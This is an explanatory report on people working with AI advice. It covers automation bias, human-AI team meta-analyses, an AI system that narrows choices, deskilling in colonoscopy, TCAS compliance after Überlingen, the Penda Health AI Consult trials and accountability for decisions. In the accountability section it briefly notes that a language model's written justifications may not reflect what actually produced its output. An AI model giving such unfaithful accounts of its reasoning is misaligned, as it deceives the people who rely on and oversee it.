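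Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* explains that it leads to two kinds of error. A clinician makes an error of commission if she gives a drug because the system wrongly recommended it, and an error of omission if she misses an infection because no alert appeared. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers found both kinds in aviation with older automation that did not use AI. The size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

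A better system can make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2022 study in which recruiters using a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters using a deliberately imperfect one.

People also ignore good advice, often because a system has given too many false alarms. Meyer cites a review in which clinicians used decision support in only 34.2% of the events where it was available. Training that only makes people more sceptical would therefore prevent some errors and cause others, so they need to be able to tell which recommendations to doubt.

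### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, mostly older kinds. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

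*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from this analysis in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. That could happen if, in every 100 cases, people corrected 6 of the AI's 27 mistakes but overrode 10 of its 73 right answers. When there are only two possible answers, a person can improve on this AI only if more than half of their overrides fall on its mistakes, which make up just 27% of its answers. Most of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm did not meet the equivalent standard.

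Results varied around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses were in decision tasks, while teams that created content made gains. It also notes that the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss. It was therefore possible that newer AI would remove the problem.

So far it has not. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a g of 0.53, meaning the average person with AI did better than about 70% of those without it. But they again did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by a g of 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself. Without that test, a study can show that a tool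 helps clinicians but can't show that clinicians improve on the tool.

The results also varied widely between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They included only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models were probably weaker than current ones. If the 2024 pattern still holds, stronger models will help people more but leave a larger gap between people working with AI and the AI alone.

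Teams of people and AI did better in experiments where they handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, since those experiments may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the infection example. Software can calculate the risk more reliably than the clinician, who can examine the patient and ask how much she minds the side effects.

Formally dividing work between people and AI may not be enough to keep the decision with the person. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, divided the work of probing AI shopping assistants for harmful answers into parts that were automated, augmented by AI, or reserved for people. One AI agent flagged possible failures and another drafted the report. The 71 participants had the final say on the flags and drafts but often accepted them with little change.

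### Forms of advice

What a person does with advice also depends on when and how she receives it. The same analysis of the infection patient could reach the clinician in four ways:

| Form of advice | What the clinician sees | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | "Treat", before she has formed a view | She follows it when it is wrong |
| Critique after she has chosen | She chooses to wait, and the system objects that waiting has the higher expected harm | She defends her first choice, or takes silence as approval |
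| Evidence for and against each option | The signs for and against infection, and the harms of treating and waiting | She lacks the time to weigh it, or the selection is slanted |
| Narrowed set of options | Only the treatments the system rates close to the best | The right treatment is missing |

Showing people the AI's recommendation first is the quickest approach and demands the least thought from them, which makes it risky. *Trusting the Tool* reviews research that found people over-rely on AI less when they decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first also leaves a record of the clinician's own choice, the advice and the final decision, so an auditor can check whether the clinician's changes of mind were improvements. AI Consult, a tool that Kenyan clinics have tried, comments on decisions that clinicians have already entered. Deciding first takes longer, and it doesn't work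 for someone who can't form an initial view without help.

The computer scientist Tim Miller argued in 2023 for the third form, in which the system gives evidence about each option but recommends none. This leaves the person to weigh the evidence, but the system is still not neutral. If it lists five signs of infection and one against, most clinicians will read the list as pointing to infection.

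Adding an explanation to a recommendation has mixed effects. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI help improved people's performance more when it came with an explanation. An explanation can improve performance and increase over-reliance at the same time. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person working alone is right 60% of the time. If persuasive explanations led her to accept every recommendation, her accuracy would rise to 80%, but she would also accept all the AI's mistakes.

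### A system that narrows the choice

Most advice requires people to judge when to trust the system, which they do badly. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by having the AI rule out the options it rates as poor and letting the person choose from the rest.

Their system scores every available action and rescales the scores so that the best action gets 1 and the worst 0. It always offers the best action, and it offers any other action *a* if

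q(a) + W ≥ 1 − ε

Here q(a) is the action's score, ε sets how much choice remains, and W is a small random boost, usually around 0.01. If the scores are 1, 0.95, 0.88, 0.40 and 0, and we ignore W, the person can choose between two actions when ε is 0.10 and among three when it is 0.15. She is limited to the highest-scoring action when ε is 0 and can choose any of the five when it is 1.

The best value of ε depends on how good the AI and the people are, so someone has to find it by trial. Because of the random boost, average results change smoothly as ε changes, which speeds up the search. The search algorithm tests the midpoint of each half of the range, drops any part that is clearly worse, splits the rest in half, and tests again with more games. Since the range includes both full automation and full choice, the best setting cannot be worse on average than either.

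Straitouri and colleagues tested the system on 1,600 people, who each played ten rounds of a game about fighting a forest fire. The forest was a grid of 100 tiles. At each step, the player put out the fire on one burning tile, while the other fires could spread to neighbouring tiles. The system greyed out the burning tiles that the player was not allowed to choose.

People did best when ε was around 0.1. On a score that essentially counts lost tiles, they then did 29.65% better than people with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI playing alone. The gain over the AI is small but unlikely to be chance (p = 0.01), and it is striking because the AI was far better at the game than the players. They evidently chose well among options that the AI rated as nearly equal.

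This was one simple game, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to real decisions. They used the same ε for every situation, though a person might need more choice in some than in others. They also say that high-stakes uses would have to account for safety and fairness.

They call ε the level of human agency, but it measures only how many options remain. A player who could see that the best tile was greyed out could not choose it. In a hospital, the system would prevent a clinician's worst mistakes but also stop her from correcting the system's mistakes. It would fail Farias and Moratori's contestability axiom, under which a person may choose any feasible action. A hospital could let her reopen the full list by giving a reason, but nobody knows how much of the gain would remain, because the experiment had no such option.

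### Losing the skill to disagree

People who rely on a system's advice may lose the ability to judge it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. The study looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

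The decline may still have had another cause. Nobody assigned the procedures at random, the periods were short, and the patients or the season may have made a difference. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for some differences between patients, but they could not rule out an effect from other differences.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

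| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest decline. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a decline, and some of them did fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

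The two studies may both be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone. That is reassuring for a hospital that plans to switch its system off, but less so for one that keeps it running and relies on its doctors to notice its mistakes, because those doctors, like the Polish ones, are still using AI.

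AI may affect trainees differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies than conventionally trained doctors, but the study compared only six doctors. Until there are larger studies, a hospital could have its doctors do some procedures without AI and track their detection rates.

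### When a pilot should not override

Aviation has a well-studied exception to the assumption, made so far, that it is good for a person to be able to override the system. Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one is at its closest. At high altitude, it warns the pilots when that time falls below 48 seconds. At 35 seconds it issues an instruction, called a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend". If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends.

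On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev with 69 people on board and a Boeing cargo aircraft with a crew of two were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the last minute. At 21:34:49, the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance systems (TCAS) issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew complied. In the Tupolev, the copilot objected, "It says 'climb'", and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction, then told the crew the other aircraft was on their right, though it was coming from the left. The copilot said again, "It says 'climb'". Five seconds later the aircraft collided, killing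 all 71 people on board.

The controller was formally in charge of the airspace but had hardly any practical means to control it. He was alone, moving between two screens ten feet apart to deal with a late arrival. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and his telephones. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger on his own display and tried three times to call, but he was not allowed to act outside his area without coordinating with Zurich. The Tupolev's copilot also had the right information, but he was sitting in a rear seat and had no assigned role on the flight.

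The Tupolev's manual described the controller's instructions as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid, while the Boeing's manual put TCAS first. German investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own procedures, so an auditor who used those manuals as the standard would have cleared both crews. The manuals were at fault because they were incompatible. A warning had come 17 months earlier, when two Japanese airliners nearly collided after one crew obeyed a controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

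Descending would have been safe if the Boeing had climbed. The danger came from one crew obeying TCAS while the other did the opposite. If two crews each independently fly the opposite way 10% of the time, exactly one of them will do so in 2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 18% of encounters, and the aircraft will then both climb or both descend. Even a pilot with good judgement can cause a collision by overriding TCAS, because the other crew is relying on him to comply.

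International rules that took effect in November 2003 strengthened pilots' duty to follow the advisory and never manoeuvre against it. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* now says that pilots shall follow the advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. According to FlightGlobal, the investigators accepted that following the advisory could mean breaking other binding rules, including right-of-way rules.

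Pilots often fail to follow TCAS advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* used European radar data and classed only 38% of advisories as followed. That figure is probably too low, because it describes the aircraft after eight seconds, about when a pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react would reach the required rate of climb or descent. Compliance was much better after 12 seconds, but crews still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly. In EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA not followed*, a survey of 3,800 pilots, the most common reason for not following an advisory was that the pilot could see the other aircraft.

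These pilots presumably thought they had information the system lacked, but on average they were wrong to rely on it. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined 1,176 advisories in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* and found that following them correctly increased the vertical distance between the aircraft, while failing to do so reduced it. Only one aircraft received an advisory in 84% of the encounters, so coordination cannot be the only reason to obey. The case for obeying also depends on the pilot having only seconds to act and on the system usually estimating the geometry better than the pilot can by eye.

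Few decisions in a hospital or a court are like this. The clinician with the infection patient usually has more than 35 seconds to decide, she may know something that isn't in the record, and no one else is acting on the assumption that she will comply. *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020) explains that even pilots may disregard an advisory if obeying it would put the aircraft in greater danger, for example by stalling it or flying it into a mountain.

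## A trial of automatic checking in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, a program called AI Consult checks clinicians' decisions during the visit. It interrupts if it finds a serious problem, but unlike a pilot with a TCAS advisory, the clinician may read the warning and keep the original decision. The check happens before the patient's outcome is known, so outcome bias can't affect it. Two large studies have tested whether AI Consult improves decisions and whether patients do better as a result.

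### How the checks work

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus an internship and usually works without a doctor. Each time the officer finishes a part of the record (complaint and vital signs, history and examination, tests, diagnosis, or treatment), AI Consult sends what she has written, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that she can ignore. Red opens a box that she must acknowledge before continuing. She can then keep her decision or change it, in which case the model checks it again.

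OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis. The blood test also showed anaemia, which the clinician had not mentioned. AI Consult flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

The normative standard is a written prompt that summarises Kenyan guidelines and Penda's protocols and gives examples of records that should get each colour. Anyone can read the prompt, but the model rates how serious a problem is without calculating expected harm, so nobody can redo its ranking as they could in the infection example.

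A red alert marks a problem where harm is likely or would be severe. A lower threshold would catch more errors but also cause more false alarms, which lead people to ignore advice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda set the threshold by rewording the prompt, changing the examples and watching how clinicians reacted. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert. At first, gaps in the patient's history often did too. Penda's team thought these alerts were reasonable but relaxed the rule because acting on all of them would have changed clinicians' habits too much. The standard therefore reflects both what good care requires and what clinicians would accept.

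The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change.

An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of its answers. They found harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the clinician adopted at least some of it in the final notes, which is consistent with automation bias. In 118 cases, the advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's original plan. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

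### The 2025 study

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although the group sizes in their paper add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main period, which began in March, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. AI Consult prevented one treatment error for about every 14 visits, which implies that the error rate fell from about 57% to 49%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* cautions that these very high rates and the study's unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the reported reductions.

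When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained a treatment error about 61% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create one. It would be more worrying if something about the AI group's records made every rater more lenient.

AI Consult also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so the researchers could see which alerts they would have received. The tool had little effect at first. In the first month, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in their group and stayed at about 40% in the other.

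The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed at 45% to 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the system could flag them. Some may instead have learned what to write to avoid a red alert.

The physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green result did not guarantee good treatment. For the choice of tests, the colours had no clear relation to the physicians' ratings.

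Penda's staff phoned patients eight days after their visit, but about 60% did not answer. Among those who did, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that chance could easily explain. Patients' satisfaction can also be a misleading measure of the quality of their care. Those who, in the physicians' view, had received inappropriate drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted.

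### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial designed to measure patients' outcomes, which began four days after the first study ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Staff phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group each patient was in. Treatment was counted as a failure if a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know the patient's group, judged each possible case.

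Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes no difference, so the trial did not show a benefit. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

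The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. When the clinician had AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for diagnoses and 71% higher for treatment plans. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Many clinicians in the control group had probably used the earlier version, which Penda's staff had consulted in nearly half of visits in mid-2024. If the control clinicians had learned from it, the trial would underestimate the effect of introducing AI Consult at a clinic that had never had it.

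### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

AI Consult looks slightly harmful in the raw figures but helpful in the adjusted ones. The researchers randomised clinicians, not patients, and the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Zimmerman, the clinic with the most patients, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, while Pipeline supplied 2% of the AI group's and 13% of the control group's. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman regardless of who provides it, the raw comparison makes AI Consult look worse than it is.

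An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 72 failures in 2,400 patients (3.0%) | 48 in 1,200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 in 1,600 (0.75%) | 28 in 2,800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 84 in 4,000 (2.1%) | 76 in 4,000 (1.9%) |

AI Consult cuts failures by a quarter at each clinic, but its overall rate is higher because most of its patients go to clinic A, where failures are more common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. An adjusted analysis mainly compares patients within the same clinic. The trial's adjusted analysis also allowed for differences between clinicians, so a few busy clinicians with many failures would affect its result less than they would affect the raw totals.

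The adjusted figure is the trial's main result and the better guide, but it depends on a statistical model and only 196 failures. The main text doesn't give the number of failures at each clinic, so readers cannot see what caused the reversal. Agweyu and colleagues note that the estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than independent estimates would give, because all 16 come from one model that pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

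### What clinicians did with red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42, or about 4%, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians did not follow 23% of the alerts. The panel judged 72% of all the clinicians' responses unjustified, but Agweyu and colleagues also give a breakdown that makes this figure easier to interpret:

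| What the clinician did | Alerts | Justified, according to the panel | Not justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 | 214 |

Most of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed part of the advice. One alert can contain several suggestions, so some of these clinicians may have followed most of them. Clinicians evidently felt able to refuse advice, but the panel judged this justified in only 18 of 232 cases.

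If the panel was right, AI Consult might have helped patients more had clinicians followed it more closely. The trial added no incentives to use it, whereas in the 2025 study the tool's effect grew after Penda began coaching. But the panel saw only records, so a clinician who ignored an alert because of something she noticed but didn't write down would look unjustified. The review also covered only red alerts, so we cannot tell from it how many serious errors the tool marked with a green tick.

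### Was the trial too small?

Ratings improved, but patients did not clearly do better. The trial may have been too small to detect a real benefit, better decisions may have made little difference to patients, or the records may have improved more than the decisions did.

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would have been a remarkable effect. A standard formula gives the number of patients needed in each group:

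n = 1.5 × 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates without and with AI Consult. The factor of 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The trial's planners included the factor of 1.5, an assumed value, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

| Failure rate falls from 2.0% to | Patients needed in both groups together |
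|---|---|
| 1.0%, as the planners assumed | 7,000 |
| 1.55%, close to the adjusted result | 41,000 |
| 1.75%, about the same relative fall as for treatment errors in 2025 | 139,000 |

The trial was therefore about a quarter of the size needed to confirm its own estimate. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, also gave a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, though he may have calculated it differently. The trial paper estimates that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take more than 100,000 patients.

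Such a trial would also need about 450 clinicians to see 41,000 patients at about 90 each, but Penda has only about 100. The factor of 1.5 is based on that number of patients per clinician and would rise if each clinician saw more.

### Small effects on patients

Better decisions might still do little for most patients. Alastair Denniston, another of the trial's authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better with little treatment. The 2025 raters found treatment errors in about half of visits, yet treatment failed within 14 days for only 2% of patients in the trial. Even if errors caused all of those failures, about 96% of errors would not have led to one.

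The trial would also have missed some benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a sound that led a specialist to diagnose a congenital heart defect. Njeri says she would otherwise have sent him home. If she had, the defect might not have caused trouble within 14 days, in which case the trial would have counted his treatment as a success.

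### Better decisions or better notes

Both studies judged decisions from written records, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the 2025 study, the median clinical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who explains a prescription may get a better rating than a colleague who prescribes the same drug without explaining why.

Language models generally found larger improvements in the 2025 records than the physicians did. GPT-4.1's ratings showed 22% fewer treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may exist because a language model had already assessed the better-rated clinicians' notes during the visits.

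The trial found little change in the clinical actions it measured. Clinicians with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, or to diagnose high blood pressure and start treating it. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, which suggests that the tool changed some prescriptions as well as the notes. This saving was larger than the $0.04 cost of running the model.

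A study in Nigeria tested more directly whether reviewers were responding to the notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had community health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each of 660 patients, read a language model's feedback and revise the plan. A physician examined and treated the same patient, then rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the feedback improved care in 95% of cases.

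The physicians who had examined the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. The feedback reduced this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia did not show that treatment had improved either. For example, the feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia, but only one was positive.

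Academic physicians read the records of 59 of these patients. By their ratings, the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. By the ratings of the physicians who had examined the same 59 patients, the reduction was 4 points, which could again be chance.

This supports the view that records can improve more than care does, but the academic physicians may have been right. The disagreement seems to have been largely about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the others may have known which patients were unlikely to keep up more aggressive treatment. The 59 patients were also not a random sample, and the health workers had a different role from Penda's clinical officers. Better notes probably explain some of the higher ratings in Kenya, but the Nigerian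 study can't show how much.

A much larger trial could show whether patients benefit from AI Consult. If it found no benefit, we would still not know whether decisions had stayed the same or had improved without helping anyone. The method used in Nigeria could help answer that with far fewer patients. Its ratings for 450 patients were precise enough to show that any reduction in plans with errors was unlikely to be more than about 4 percentage points. The 2025 reduction in treatment errors at Penda was about 7 points. If Penda's clinicians recorded their plans before and after each alert, and physicians then examined the same patients, a few hundred visits might be enough to show whether a reduction of that size was real.

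## The case for holding a person accountable

Suppose a clinician at Penda keeps her plan after a red alert, the patient gets worse, and the family asks why. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to others and to bear consequences for it. There is a good argument that this duty should fall on her and not on the software, but the argument depends on how much control she really had.

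### Cause, liability, blame and accountability

People use "responsibility" to mean several things, and a person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose the clinician in the infection example treats the patient when the risk is 10%, and the patient has a severe allergic reaction that nobody could have foreseen.

| | Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Whose action helped to bring about the harm? | The clinician's, because she ordered the drug |
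| Blame | Who did wrong? | Nobody, because treating was the better choice on what she knew |
| Liability | Who must pay compensation? | Perhaps the hospital, if the law does not require proof of fault |
| Accountability | Who must explain and justify the decision? | The clinician |

She can therefore be accountable without being at fault. If she gives good reasons for her decision, no further action may be needed. If her reasons are poor, she might need more training or, after repeated failures, lose the right to make such decisions.

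### The argument

The argument for holding her accountable has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A person gravely affected by a decision has a claim to reasons from someone who can answer for it.
2. Present-day AI systems cannot answer for a decision in that sense.
3. Developers and institutions do not judge the individual case.
4. The human decision-maker has enough control and knowledge to answer for her choice.
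5. So the human decision-maker should be accountable for it.

Nothing here makes her the only accountable person. A hospital that gave her bad software would have to answer for that as well.

The first premise fits the philosopher Angela Smith's view that being responsible for something means being open to demands to justify it. Reasons are also useful because a person who doesn't know why an official refused her claim cannot easily dispute the refusal. But some people would give up the explanation for a better result. If an unexplained system caused 200 units of harm per hundred patients and clinicians who explained themselves caused 300, a patient could sensibly choose the system. The claim to reasons is harder to set aside in a bail hearing, because the defendant did not choose the court and cannot go to another one.

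### Whether a system can answer

A language model can write a justification for almost any decision, but this does not refute the second premise, because the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the output, as Anthropic's experiment with hints showed. Answering for a decision also requires more than explaining it accurately. A clinician who answers to a family can accept that she wronged them, promise to act differently, and lose something if she doesn't. A hospital can alter or replace a model that performs badly, but doing so does not make the model answerable to the patient.

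Leo XIV defended a similar view in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. He said that machines are tools, not persons, and do not know from within what responsibility means. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing a "faceless entity". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who heard the address, endorses its main points in *Report from the Vatican* (2026).

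Companies are legal persons too, and courts can make them pay although they feel nothing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes a similarly practical approach to AI. It describes the hardest case as an AI that causes harm, has no identifiable human owner, and might keep running for a long time without oversight. If a court could treat such a system as a person with assets, its victims might at least get compensation.

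That would settle liability, but it would not give anyone reasons for the decision. Company personhood works partly because a court can question the directors and staff. An AI with legal personhood and little money could shield the firm that profits from it against victims' claims, which is what the Pope seems to fear. In a clinic or a court there is also no missing owner to replace, because the hospital chose the software and the clinician signed the order. Making the software a legal person would solve no problem there and might create a new one.

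### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn could leave nobody responsible for what they do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates his reasoning. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but they cannot foresee how a learning machine will behave, so they have too little control over it to be fairly held responsible. Society must then either ban the machine or accept a "responsibility gap". In 2007 Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argued, the programmer did not choose the act, the commander could not control it, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

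The argument counts against the third and fourth premises together. If neither the developer nor the user can predict what the system will do, perhaps neither can fairly be held accountable for the result.

The responsibility gap is smaller for decision support than for weapons, because the system's output harms nobody until a person acts on it, and she can decline to. She also doesn't need to predict each output to be answerable for relying on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, give the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. She couldn't have known how it would land, but she can't blame the coin, because she chose to rely on it. A clinician who relies on a model is similarly answerable for whether relying on it was reasonable, given what she knew about how often it was wrong.

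Some gaps will remain, and Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided them into four kinds in 2021. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) applies these to teams of people and robot swarms in emergencies, and observes that a nominal human supervisor does not close any of them. In a hospital, a real decision-maker would close some:

| Gap | What is missing | What would close it in the infection case |
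|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom people can fairly blame | Nothing, if everyone acted well |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain the decision | A clinician who understood the advice and chose for her own reasons |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | A hospital that publishes its harm figures and results |
| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated to prevent harm | Staff with the time and authority to act on a doubt |

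A culpability gap is not obviously a problem. When a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction, nobody is to blame and there is no reason to look for someone who is. The philosopher Peter Königs has questioned whether responsibility gaps matter as much as most of this literature assumes. A gap in explanation seems worse, because it leaves the patient's family with no one to ask about what happened.

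*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible for collectives of people and AI agents under formally specified conditions. The proof applies only where those conditions hold, and one clinician who receives a single recommendation and decides for one patient is a much simpler case. The theorem is therefore a better reason to avoid building such collectives for grave decisions than to excuse the clinician.

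### Blame without control

The strongest objection to the fourth premise is that many people who formally make a decision have hardly any control over it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technological system.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level, and they inferred from misleading readings that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems, but it too wrote that the accident would have been minor "except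 for human failures". The managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe whose repair set off the accident, but had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was partly to blame, because investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. A company that pays someone to watch a car drive itself for hours should expect that person's attention to wander.

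The argument for accountability applies only to people for whom the fourth premise is true, so the crumple zone does not refute it. If the clinician could not select "wait" at 3 a.m. without an absent consultant's approval, she did not have control and should not answer for the treatment. In practice, however, the record shows her name on the order but not the consultant's absence, so a reviewer will tend to assume that she had a choice. It would be fairer to make the hospital prove that she had the authority, information and time to decide otherwise before anyone faults her.

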